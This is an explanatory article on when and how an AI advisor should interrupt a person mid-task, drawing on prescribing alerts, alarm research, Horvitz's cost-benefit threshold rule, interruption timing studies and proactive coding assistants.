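# When and how an AI advisor should interrupt a human during a live task

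## What an interrupting advisor decides

An AI advisor watches a person carry out a task and offers advice, while the person makes the decisions. Hospitals use such systems to check prescriptions, carmakers use them to warn of collisions, and software companies build them into writing and programming assistants. Many send alerts, which are messages the person did not ask for. An alert that arrives in time can prevent a mistake, but it also takes attention away from the work, and people who receive too many may stop reading them.

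*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces AI research on when a system should act unasked to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. In 1999 he wrote about mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the system may take the next step. Engineers who design alarms for cars and aircraft have worked on a closely related problem for at least as long, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

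### Four decisions about one prescription

Suppose a doctor is treating an elderly patient for a urinary tract infection. The patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and the doctor is about to prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic inhibits an enzyme that helps break down warfarin, so taking the two together can cause bleeding. The review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* summarizes a study in which warfarin users aged 65 or over who took this antibiotic had 2.7 times the odds of a hospital stay for bleeding. An AI advisor has access to the patient's record and the half-finished order.

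Whether the advisor should interrupt depends on what the doctor has already considered, which the record may not show. If the doctor has overlooked the patient's warfarin while prescribing an antibiotic, an alert could prevent a bleed. If the doctor has seen it, ruled out the other antibiotics and planned extra blood tests, the same alert only causes a delay.

When to speak is a separate decision. The alert could appear when the doctor opens the record, picks the drug or signs the order, but by signing, the doctor may already have explained the treatment to the patient. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025), a case series, describes a large health system where staff moved an alert reminding clinicians to screen patients for HIV to the point where clinicians order laboratory tests. The alert then fired 87% less often, while monthly screening orders rose from 3,561 to 4,547. This was a before-and-after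 comparison, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed, but it shows that interruptions can fall sharply without a drop in screening.

The designer also has to choose how insistent the alert should be. A passive alert, such as a colored mark beside the drug's name, lets the doctor continue without opening it. An interruptive alert covers the screen until the doctor responds. A hard stop blocks the order entirely or until the doctor takes a special step, such as calling a pharmacist. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends interruptive alerts only for high-severity warnings. Clinicians overlook serious warnings that do not interrupt them, but interrupting them with trivial warnings makes them less sensitive to other alerts.

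The advisor must also decide how much to say. The same guidelines call for describing the problem in fewer than ten words, with the unsafe event, its cause and its severity at the top and the pharmacology behind a link. "Warfarin with this antibiotic: high risk of serious bleeding" would meet the limit. A language model could just as easily produce three accurate paragraphs on enzymes, alternative drugs and dosing, but a doctor with a patient in the room would have to search them for the warning.

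An advisor can be good at the underlying task and still make these decisions badly. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of AI model and supporting software on simulated assistant work lasting several days. Scores for finding and doing useful work correlated only weakly with scores for scheduling that work well (r = 0.31) and for judging how far to proceed without the user's approval (r = 0.34).

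### True alerts and false alarms

Suppose the advisor's job is to catch serious prescribing errors. Each order either contains such an error or does not, and the advisor either speaks or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Advisor speaks | Advisor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error present | True alert | Miss |
| No serious error | False alarm | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of error-free orders on which the system stays silent. Developers usually report these two figures, because they describe the detector and can come from a test set. The doctor at the screen experiences a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, meaning how common errors are to begin with:

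positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If an advisor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reviews 10,000 prescribing decisions, 200 of which contain a serious error, it catches 180 errors and misses 20. It also raises false alarms on 490 of the 9,800 sound decisions, so doctors see 670 alerts, of which only 27% are correct. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 98 and increase the share of correct alerts to 65%. Raising sensitivity to 100% while leaving specificity at 95% would catch all 200 errors, but only 29% of the alerts would be correct.

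A base rate of 2% may be too high. *Burnout, depression, and medication errors among family physicians*, a study of primary care units in Alexandria, Egypt, rated only 0.11% of prescribing errors as serious. Even if every prescription contained an error, about 11 in 10,000 prescriptions would contain a serious one. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about one in 50 of the advisor's alerts would then be correct. Studies define "serious" differently, so this figure only illustrates how much the result can change with the base rate.

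Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when the event it detects is rare. The University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* describes a camera system that detects when a clinician draws a drug from the wrong vial, with 99.6% sensitivity and 98.8% specificity. If one draw in 1,000 involved this error (an assumed rate, for illustration), 10,000 draws would produce about 10 true alerts and 120 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts would be right. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same argument about collision alarms in cars.

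A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system interrupts, but the same detector will then miss more errors. Reducing both false alarms and missed errors takes a better detector or better information, such as a record of whether the doctor has already ordered the extra blood tests.

### Tuned out or over-trusted

An advisor can fail because people stop listening to it. People respond less to useful alerts after getting too many alerts or irrelevant ones, which is called alert fatigue. Hospital clinicians frequently override alerts, either dismissing them or proceeding against them.

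Redundant advice, as well as false alarms, may make people less likely to follow an advisor. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) simulates an advisor whose advice is always correct. The simulated person alternates between familiar decisions, which they always get right alone, and unfamiliar ones, which they get right alone 30% of the time. Each piece of redundant advice lowers the chance that the person follows the next one by 30%, so five in a row cut that chance from 100% to 17%. Advice that would have prevented a mistake raises it again. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the person was correct 85% of the time with constant advice and 77% with none. A policy that accounted for the person's declining engagement reached 91%, mainly by withholding advice on familiar decisions.

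The advantage shrank to three percentage points in a wider set of simulations with the same settings. It disappeared when the person was only 80% accurate on familiar decisions, because advice was then worth giving every time. Steyvers and Mayer assumed the rule by which engagement falls and did not test it on people. Their model supports the narrower claim that even correct advice can reduce engagement if the person did not need it.

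The opposite failure is automation bias: following a system's advice, or trusting its silence, without enough checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* documents both forms in simulated prescribing. Trusting silence is the harder form to guard against. In the worked example with 95% specificity, the advisor stays silent on 9,330 decisions, of which 9,310 (99.8%) are sound. The percentage is high largely because 98% of decisions would be sound without an advisor. A doctor who stops checking when the advisor is silent will be right on almost every order but won't catch the 20 errors the system missed.

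Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "compliance" for acting when a system gives a warning and "reliance" for relaxing when it gives none. Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In Meyer's analysis, a rational person's compliance would depend on how often warnings are right, and their reliance on how often the system is right to stay silent.

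In experiments, people's compliance with an alarm and their reliance on it have not been independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no aid, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

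The alarm with many false alarms harmed performance the most. Students who had it took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds with no aid and 0.42 seconds with the perfect alarm. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid, although 56% of their alerts were right, about twice the share in the prescribing example. The alarm never missed a failure, but their joystick work suffered even while it was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge themselves. The miss-prone alarm made people check the gauge more during silence but did not slow their response when it sounded.

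Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), found a similar asymmetry with a system that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat." The green cue's accuracy stayed at 90%, but students relied on it when the red cue was right 95% of the time and stopped relying on it when the red cue was right only 75% of the time. The students also distrusted the system more than it deserved, and would have scored better by simply obeying the cues.

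In both experiments the target event occurred on half of the trials, whereas serious errors in a clinic are rare, and the participants were students with little at stake. Results from driving are also less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, and some earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance across different rates of false alarm. The laboratory work still gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that false alarms are safe, because a false alarm can slow the person's response to the next real alert and leave them less free to look away between alerts.

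### Four measures of success

A claim that an advisor "works" can mean at least four things. The first is good timing, meaning that the advice came at a moment that suited the people involved. *When Should AI Chime In?* measures only this. It holds an AI's contribution to a group chat fixed, varies where it appears, and compares the placement with the participants' judgments. The second is acceptance, meaning that the person did what the advisor suggested. The third is better decisions, meaning that people with the advisor choose correctly more often than people without it, counting any mistakes the advisor caused. The fourth is better final outcomes, meaning fewer bleeds, crashes or deaths.

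Acceptance is the easiest of these to log and to misread. A doctor who drops the antibiotic after an alert might have dropped it anyway, which is why Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance against trials without a cue. A doctor may also be right to override the alert, in which case expert reviewers class the override as appropriate. Pressure can also raise acceptance without helping the patient. Penn Medicine tested an alert that was close to a hard stop for this pair of drugs, and it changed far more orders than standard practice did. A review board ended the trial because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, though none came to harm.

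In a scenario study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust dropped sharply after an assistant once misjudged how far to act without approval, even when its work was correct. Better decisions also may not measurably improve health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI advisor in 16 Kenyan clinics. Expert reviewers judged most of the sampled high-severity alerts sound, clinicians followed many of them only in part, and treatment plans improved, but the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups. Measuring only alert quality, clinicians' responses or treatment plans would have given a different result for the same product.

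### Four views on when to speak

Researchers and designers have proposed four main ways to decide when an advisor should speak, and a single product can use different ones for different alerts.

On the cost-benefit view, the advisor should speak whenever the expected benefit of its advice exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. *PASK* (2026), a paper on proactive AI agents, expresses this balance as the value of the help minus a weighted penalty for intrusion. Those who put timing first would have the advisor wait for a pause in the work, because even good advice can disrupt at the wrong moment, as *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) argues. Advocates of restraint would have it speak only when the person asks or is likely to need help, although *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) points out that people must notice their own difficulty before they can ask. Where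 a mistake could cause grave harm, some designers would have the system block the action until the person changes course or takes a deliberate extra step.

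## Interrupting when the expected benefit exceeds the cost

An advisor is rarely certain that a person is about to make a mistake, so the cost-benefit view has to use probabilities. In the 1990s, Horvitz and others at Microsoft worked out how to do this for spreadsheets and email, and a lot of later work builds on their papers.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 to infer what software users were trying to do and what help they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which people working in the spreadsheet program Excel were led to think that an experimental help system was advising them. The advice came from human experts in another room, who could see the user's screen. The experts could often work out what a user wanted, though with difficulty, and their wrong guesses caused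 problems. Users took bad advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts thought this meant they had guessed right, so they gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious about offering help.

The Lumière prototype for Excel estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, based on evidence such as a pause after searching through several menus. When the probability passed a threshold, a small window offered suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it disappeared with a short apology. Users could adjust the threshold with a slider, which Horvitz calls a "volume control" for interruptions in *Lumiere Project*. The researchers also tried setting the threshold by cost-benefit analysis.

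The Office Assistant, the animated helper in Office 97 that many people remember as a paperclip, used Lumière's methods to interpret requests for help. Microsoft left out the part that decided when to offer help unasked, along with the lasting profile of each user's skills and most of the analysis of action sequences. The Office team wrote a fairly simple set of rules that brought the character forward with tips. Horvitz recalls that the researchers had worried this would distract users, and he told Salon (1997) that the Assistant was "very much a first pass." Its tips did not follow the cost-benefit view, so complaints about the Assistant are weak evidence against that view. But Office users never tried the researchers' version, so nobody knows whether they would have liked it better.

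### The threshold rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates the general rule with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings it mentioned. When the user opened a message, there were four possible outcomes, because the user might or might not want to schedule something and LookOut might or might not act. Horvitz assigns each outcome a value to the user and weights it by its probability. The program should act when acting has the higher expected value. Acting and not acting are equally good at one threshold probability, so the program only has to check whether its estimate of the probability that the user wants to schedule something is above or below that threshold.

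The same reasoning works for the prescribing advisor, with an allowance for doctors who ignore correct alerts or follow false ones. It needs six quantities:

- p, the probability that the order contains a serious error
- a, the chance that the doctor heeds a correct alert
- L, the loss that the error would cause and that heeding the alert averts
- c, the cost of interrupting, whether or not the alert is correct
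- b, the chance that the doctor follows a false alert
- H, the harm that following a false alert does

If the advisor stays silent, the expected loss is pL. If it speaks, the doctor may still ignore a correct alert, which leaves an expected loss of p(1 − a)L. The interruption costs c, and the risk that the doctor follows a false alert adds (1 − p)bH. Speaking is better when

pL > p(1 − a)L + c + (1 − p)bH

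Subtracting p(1 − a)L from both sides leaves the expected benefit on the left and the expected cost on the right:

p·a·L > c + (1 − p)·b·H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (c + bH) ÷ (aL + bH)

Suppose L = 1,000, a = 0.5, c = 10, b = 0.1 and H = 200, all in the same unit of harm. The threshold is then 30 ÷ 520, or about 0.06. The advisor should speak even when it is almost 94% sure that the order is fine, because a missed error does much more harm than an interruption.

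If doctors act on only one correct alert in ten, a falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 30 ÷ 120, or 0.25, so the advisor must be surer before it interrupts. Too much trust can also raise the threshold. If a stays at 0.5 but doctors follow half of all false alerts, the threshold is 110 ÷ 600, or about 0.18.

The threshold applies to each alert separately. In the earlier prescribing example, 27% of alerts were correct, far above the 6% threshold, but that figure is an average. Some of those alerts may have had only a 2% chance of being right, and an advisor following the rule would have withheld them.

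### The case for weighing costs

The best argument for the rule is that designers cannot really avoid it. Anyone who picks a threshold by feel is still judging how bad a missed error is compared with a needless interruption. Horvitz argues that thresholds set directly by designers or users imply an unwritten model of expected value. If a hospital writes down its numbers, its staff can at least debate them.

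Under this rule, the threshold also depends on the situation. In Horvitz's account, it should be higher when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help does more harm then, and lower when the user is rushed, because they lose more by going without help they wanted.

Besides acting or doing nothing, the system can ask the user a question. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user does want help, asking first is less useful than helping right away. Questions therefore tend to be best when the probability that the user wants help is neither high nor low. LookOut did nothing when this probability was below one threshold, acted when it was above a higher one, and asked the user in between. The prescribing advisor could similarly ask whether the doctor has planned extra blood tests. Microsoft's guidelines for AI products also recommend clarifying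 the user's goals or scaling back the service when the system is unsure of those goals.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), applied the approach to email alerts. They measured an alert's value against what would have happened without it. An alert about an urgent message has little value if the person would have checked their inbox a minute later. By the same logic, if a pharmacist reviews every order before the patient gets the drug, L should include only the harm the pharmacist would fail to prevent.

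To estimate the cost of interrupting, the system uses the user's calendar, the sound in the room and their keyboard and mouse activity to assign a probability to each state the user might be in, such as writing, browsing or sitting in a meeting. It then averages the cost across those states, weighted by their probabilities. Combining several messages into one alert can also be worthwhile, because the benefits add up while the user is interrupted only once, though for longer.

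The group built this approach into a family of email programs called Priorities. In one test on 200 messages, the software's urgency scores had a correlation of 0.9 with one researcher's scores. The result suggests that software could estimate urgency well for one person's inbox, but the test did not measure whether the alerts helped anyone work better.

### Waiting, with a deadline

The advisor can also hold an alert for a better moment. It should keep waiting as long as the expected reduction in disruption outweighs the expected loss from delay.

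Suppose the advisor puts the chance of an error at 20% while the doctor is talking to the patient. With the first set of figures above, an alert now would have a net value of 74 units: 100 in expected losses averted, minus 16 for the risk that the doctor follows a false alert and 10 for the interruption. The doctor has a 20% chance of finishing the conversation in the next ten seconds, after which an alert would interrupt nothing, so waiting avoids an expected 2 units of disruption. But if the doctor signs the order first, the alert comes too late and its 74 units of value are lost. Waiting ten seconds is better only if the chance that the doctor signs in that time is below about 3%.

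Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long to wait. Under bounded deferral, the system delivers an alert when the person becomes free or when a maximum wait runs out, whichever comes first. Let f(t) be the loss from delaying the alert by time t, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy by then. Waiting a little longer pays while

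c × [−g′(t) ÷ g(t)] > f′(t)

The term in brackets is the rate at which people who are still busy become free, and f′(t) is the rate at which the loss from delay grows. If waiting longer always does more harm than good, the system should speak at once. If it always does more good than harm, the system should wait until the person is free, however long that takes. A deadline makes sense when delay does little harm at first and then suddenly does much more, as it would when the doctor is about to sign. The system should then interrupt as the loss begins to climb, provided that the expected total loss is lower than if it waited indefinitely.

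In an office, a short wait may be enough to avoid most alerts during busy spells. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees and found that the spells lasted 43 seconds on average. Using a week of email from two employees, they also calculated that delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the number arriving during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other.

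The employees had defined "busy" themselves, with rules about which program was open and whether anyone was talking nearby. The researchers counted interruptions but did not measure the quality of anyone's work, as experiments on natural pauses in a task do. A doctor's busy spells may last longer than these employees' did, and an alert about an order loses its value sooner than most emails do.

### Estimating the inputs

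One objection is that nobody knows the right numbers to use, and the threshold depends on them. In the prescribing example, lowering L from 1,000 to 200 raises the threshold from 0.06 to 0.25, and raising L to 5,000 instead lowers the threshold to about 0.01.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with GitHub Copilot, an AI that suggests code as programmers type. Ideally, Copilot would show a suggestion only when it was likely to save the programmer time. Calculating this requires the probability that the programmer accepts the suggestion and the time they would spend checking it, editing it or writing the code themselves. The best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation, little better than always guessing the median.

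The researchers instead used only the probability of acceptance, and hid suggestions that programmers were very likely to reject. In data from 535 programmers, this method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions Copilot had shown, and programmers had rejected about 95% of the suggestions it would have hidden. GitHub later put a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

Rough estimates are enough for clear cases, because the advisor only needs to know which side of the threshold a case falls on. If L could be anything from 200 to 5,000, an order with a 50% chance of error still calls for an alert and one with a 0.1% chance does not. But when serious errors are rare, many suspicious orders will have an error probability between 1% and 25%, where the decision to alert depends on the value chosen for L.

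Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance as the reward for choosing which suggestions to show could lower the quality of the suggestions shown. Counting responses can also understate how useful alerts are. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that only about a quarter of email notifications led users to switch to their email immediately, yet users highly valued the awareness the notifications provided.

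The estimated probability of an error also needs to be accurate. A system is calibrated if, among the orders it gives a 20% chance of error, about 20% contain one. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that watches people code, write or go about daily tasks, and estimates whether they need help and whether they would accept it. With an uncalibrated model, a cost-based threshold caught only 39% of the moments that called for help, while a plain 50% threshold caught 92% and raised fewer false alarms.

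After training and calibration, the full system caught 99% of those moments, using a threshold that also depended on how likely the person was to need help. About 23% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier assistant. A panel of three AI models classified offers as welcome or unwanted, and its labels matched human judgments 89% of the time in a sample. The rule used fixed costs, however, and Fu and colleagues note that missing a chance to help would in practice be worse near a deadline.

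An advisor may also have trouble learning from experience. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can observe how people respond when it speaks, but not whether they needed help when it stayed silent. Training on those responses can bias the system toward speaking when advice is easy to accept rather than when people need it. A hospital could collect some of the missing data by running the advisor in shadow mode, where its alerts are logged but not shown, and having experts review the orders. That would help estimate p, but not how often doctors would heed the alerts.

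### Costs that build up across alerts

An alert can be worth sending on its own but not after accounting for its effect on later alerts. An advisor that evaluates each alert separately may miss this effect, such as the falling engagement simulated in *When not to help*. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) warns that people in stressful situations will quickly discard an aid that alerts them every second.

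An advisor may also have to decide which of several alerts to raise first. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal assistant that notices a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event and a sign that its user has not moved for hours. The work warning should come first, unless the school messages are about an injured child. Checking each alert against a fixed threshold would not rank them.

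Defenders can answer by counting future costs as well. *PASK* weighs help against intrusion over the whole interaction rather than at each moment. Tang and colleagues go further and limit the total cost of interruptions, which in effect raises the cost of every alert. If the limit added 20 units to the original c of 10, the threshold in the prescribing example would rise from 0.06 to about 0.10. Their calculation also assigns a value to silence, because an advisor that waits may learn more and can still speak later.

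A simple cap on the number of interruptions may work better than trying to estimate the burden of each one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. It scored the burden on the user by adding a penalty for every question, and a further penalty if the question was hard to read or unnecessary.

| Policy | Task score | Burden on the user |
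|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Ask when the estimated value of the answer exceeds a set cost | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Cap of one to three questions (average) | 44.7 | 13.7 |

Comparing each question's value with its cost did not reduce the burden, while capping the number of questions more than halved it and lowered the task score by about a tenth. This is evidence against one way of applying the rule, though more accurate estimates of each question's value might have improved the result. A cap is also riskier for warnings than for questions. An advisor limited to three alerts per shift would have to stay silent about a fourth serious error, whereas an added penalty for interrupting would still allow an alert when enough was at stake.

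### What only the person knows

The advisor does not know about the doctor's unrecorded plan for extra blood tests. Similarly, it cannot tell whether a programmer who has paused is thinking or reading documentation. To measure how much this missing information matters, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each suggestion, which Copilot's usage logs do not record. A model predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion with 62% accuracy without the labels and 84% with them.

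Horvitz proposed that the system treat the user's goals as uncertain, ask when the uncertainty matters, and give the user some control. LookOut let people enter their own values for each outcome or set the thresholds directly. This suits a calendar program, where the person interrupted is also the one helped. In prescribing, interruptions mostly burden the doctor, while errors mostly harm the patient. A doctor who turns the alerts down may judge their own annoyance correctly but misjudge the patient's risk, so a hospital has reason to keep some control over the threshold.

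### The rule in new AI systems

*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI models that follow a task through a camera. It studies a headset-based assistant that guides people through physical tasks, such as making a pin-back button. The assistant has to notice when a person has finished a step and give the next instruction without being asked. If it speaks late, it wastes the person's time, but speaking early can confuse them or cause a mistake. The researchers therefore measured how much of the possible time saving a system achieved and applied a strict penalty for speaking too soon.

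They tested several leading models on recordings of people at work. Results varied widely with the model and the instructions it received, and no combination was clearly best. They concluded that the models needed to improve a lot before tests with users would be informative. Part of the difficulty is in the tasks themselves, because even people who could watch the whole recording could not always tell when a step was complete, for example when someone had crushed the mint for a drink enough. In those cases they waited to see when the person stopped.

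## Waiting for a pause in the work

Some researchers think that how much an interruption disrupts someone's work depends mostly on when it comes. They would have an advisor wait for a breakpoint, a moment between two parts of a task when the person has little to hold in mind.

A doctor is at a breakpoint after signing one order and before starting the next. In the middle of an order, the doctor may have just picked an antibiotic and mean to check the patient's kidney function before setting the dose. If an alert about another patient appears then, the doctor may deal with it, return to the order and fill in the usual dose without checking.

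### How people lose their place

In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain such lapses with a model of how people remember goals, meaning intentions such as the doctor's plan to check kidney function. Psychologists had often assumed that the mind stores goals in a stack, so that finishing one task automatically brings back the one beneath it. Altmann and Trafton argue that goals have no special store and that people forget them much as they forget other things.

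In the model, every goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Old goals fade gradually, so some always remain to interfere with the current one. To start a new task, a person has to strengthen its goal until it is more active than any other, which takes time. Activation also fluctuates at random, so a goal that is only slightly ahead can still be overtaken.

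When the doctor turns to an alert, dealing with it becomes the strongest goal, and the kidney check begins to fade from memory. Afterwards the doctor needs a cue to remember the check, such as a kidney test result next to the dose field. The cue has to be there both when the doctor breaks off, so that the doctor can link it to the check, and when the doctor returns. Altmann and Trafton tested the model against people's times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players repeatedly have to put off one move until they have made another.

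Researchers often measure the harm of an interruption by the resumption lag, the time a person needs to get back into the task afterwards. If goals fade from memory, the lag should be longer after long interruptions, and also after demanding ones, which leave less chance to rehearse the suspended goal. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports both effects in three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed a puzzle faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption began, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed by the time they came back.

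These findings suggest ways to make an alert less disruptive whenever it arrives. A small mark could appear a second or two before the full message, and the message could leave the half-finished order in view. An alert that suddenly covers the screen hides the order just when the doctor would be forming a mental link to it.

Keeping alerts short is not enough to prevent errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a computer task with a fixed sequence of steps, each with its own rule. One step was to judge whether a character was underlined or in italics. The participants were 300 undergraduates, according to HealthDay's *Even Brief Interruptions Dramatically Increase Errors*. The computer occasionally interrupted them and asked them to type a few letters. On the trials that followed, interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds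 doubled the rate of sequence errors, such as skipping or repeating a step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

Reading a ten-word alert takes about 2.8 seconds, so even an alert that meets the usability guidelines could make someone lose their place. The students made no more errors than usual within steps, which suggests that they were still paying attention but had forgotten where they were in the sequence. The risk should therefore be greatest in work where people keep track of the sequence in their heads. A form that shows which fields are still empty gives people some of the cues they need to find their place again.

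### Experiments with breakpoints

People who watch a recording of someone else's work mostly agree on where one part of it ends and the next begins. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) distinguishes three sizes of these boundaries, or breakpoints, in computer work. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint is going from editing code to compiling and debugging it, a medium one is moving to another file in the same project, and a coarse one is leaving the project to use a media player.

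In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey asked 25 people to mark the breakpoints in recordings of three office tasks. Sixteen students then did the tasks: correcting a document, summarizing a video clip and finding a professor's publication online. In most trials, a full-screen window interrupted them with a news story, for which they had to choose a headline. An experimenter who could see the student's screen triggered the window at a moment the researchers had predicted would be good or bad, or at random. In the editing task, the predicted good moment was just after the student finished a correction, and the bad one was during a correction.

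The students rated their annoyance 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and their frustration 49% higher. They also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at good moments. But the timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag. The software logged events only to the nearest second, so it may have missed small differences. Some of the annoyance had little to do with breakpoints. In the video task, the badly timed window covered the clip, and many students turned the sound down to read the news story.

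Other experiments did find effects on the work itself. Bailey and Konstan (2006) interrupted people during or between short tasks, such as adding numbers or reading a passage. According to Iqbal and Bailey, interruptions during a task made people take up to 27% longer to finish it and commit up to twice as many errors.

In many of these early experiments, the researchers had located the breakpoints in advance and triggered the interruptions by hand. An advisor would have to detect breakpoints in work it had not seen before. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, built statistical models to do this. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling breakpoints of different sizes apart. People were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were held until a breakpoint than when they arrived immediately.

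Larger breakpoints tend to be less disruptive, but they come less often, so the message has to wait longer. *Oasis* describes a system that lets each application choose which size to wait for. Iqbal and Bailey found that the right size depended on how relevant the message was to the person's work. An advisor might hold a reminder about overdue training until the doctor finishes with a patient, but it would have to deliver a warning about the current order at a much smaller breakpoint.

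### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

The advisor does not have to choose the moment itself. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) distinguishes four methods. An immediate interruption requires the person's attention as soon as it arises. With a negotiated interruption, the system announces that it has something and the person decides when to deal with it. With a mediated one, software judges when the person is free enough to be interrupted. A scheduled interruption comes at a fixed time.

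*Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999) compares the methods in an experiment with 36 people, who played a video game in which characters jumped from a building. Players moved a pair of stretcher-bearers to catch each jumper three times, at three different places, and lost the jumper if they missed once. In each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 59 characters jumped and 80 small puzzles interrupted the game. Players had to match shapes or colors in each puzzle while the game kept running, hidden from view. McFarlane compares the task to the work of emergency dispatchers and radar operators, who have to follow several developing situations while remaining available for questions.

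| Method | How it worked in the game | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Each puzzle appeared as soon as it arose | Players solved puzzles soonest and left few undone | Most puzzle errors and most switching between tasks |
| Negotiated | The screen flashed and the player chose when to switch | Most jumpers saved | Players put puzzles off and left more undone |
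| Mediated | Software held puzzles until few jumpers were on screen | Few puzzles left undone | Saved about as many jumpers as the immediate method |
| Scheduled | Puzzles came in batches every 25 seconds | Least switching between tasks | Fewest jumpers saved |

McFarlane concluded that negotiation was the best method overall, but that immediate interruption was best when small delays in starting the interrupting task are critical. Seventeen of the 36 participants preferred negotiation to the other methods, but nine ranked it third or last.

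With the mediated method, which is closest to an AI that waits for a pause, players made fewer keystrokes per jumper saved than with immediate interruptions, but did not save significantly more jumpers. The software measured how busy players were only by counting the jumpers on the screen, so a better measure might have helped. The players themselves could plan ahead, and some moved the stretcher-bearers to where the next jumper would land, solved a puzzle and returned in time for the catch.

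In a hospital, a passive alert works much like a negotiated interruption. McFarlane's players could put off puzzles with little harm, but a doctor who puts off a warning about a dangerous order may sign the order before reading the warning.

McFarlane warned against generalizing too far from a laboratory game, and noted that the results might have been different if the two tasks had depended on each other. The puzzles had nothing to do with the jumpers, but an advisor's alert usually concerns the work it interrupts.

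### AI help for programmers

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers interruptions related to the work. Fifteen professional developers spent five days working on their own projects with a programming assistant that offered to improve the quality of their code. It made 229 offers, each a small notice that the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

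The offers came at three moments. Most appeared just after a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history, and developers opened 52% of these 155. Another 39 appeared after a developer rejected an edit suggested by the AI. Developers opened only 31% of those and dismissed 62%, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement." The remaining 35 appeared when a developer gave the AI an unclear instruction. Developers opened 46% of these and dismissed 23%.

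Kuo and colleagues conclude that suggestions work best at natural boundaries in the work. Their results fit that conclusion but also fit others. Developers opened offers that followed an unclear instruction, which comes in the middle of a task, almost as often as offers that followed a commit. With only 35 offers, that gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. Developers who had just rejected the AI's work may not have wanted more of it. The type of help also changed with the moment, since offers after a commit were for a review of finished code, while the others dealt with a request still in progress.

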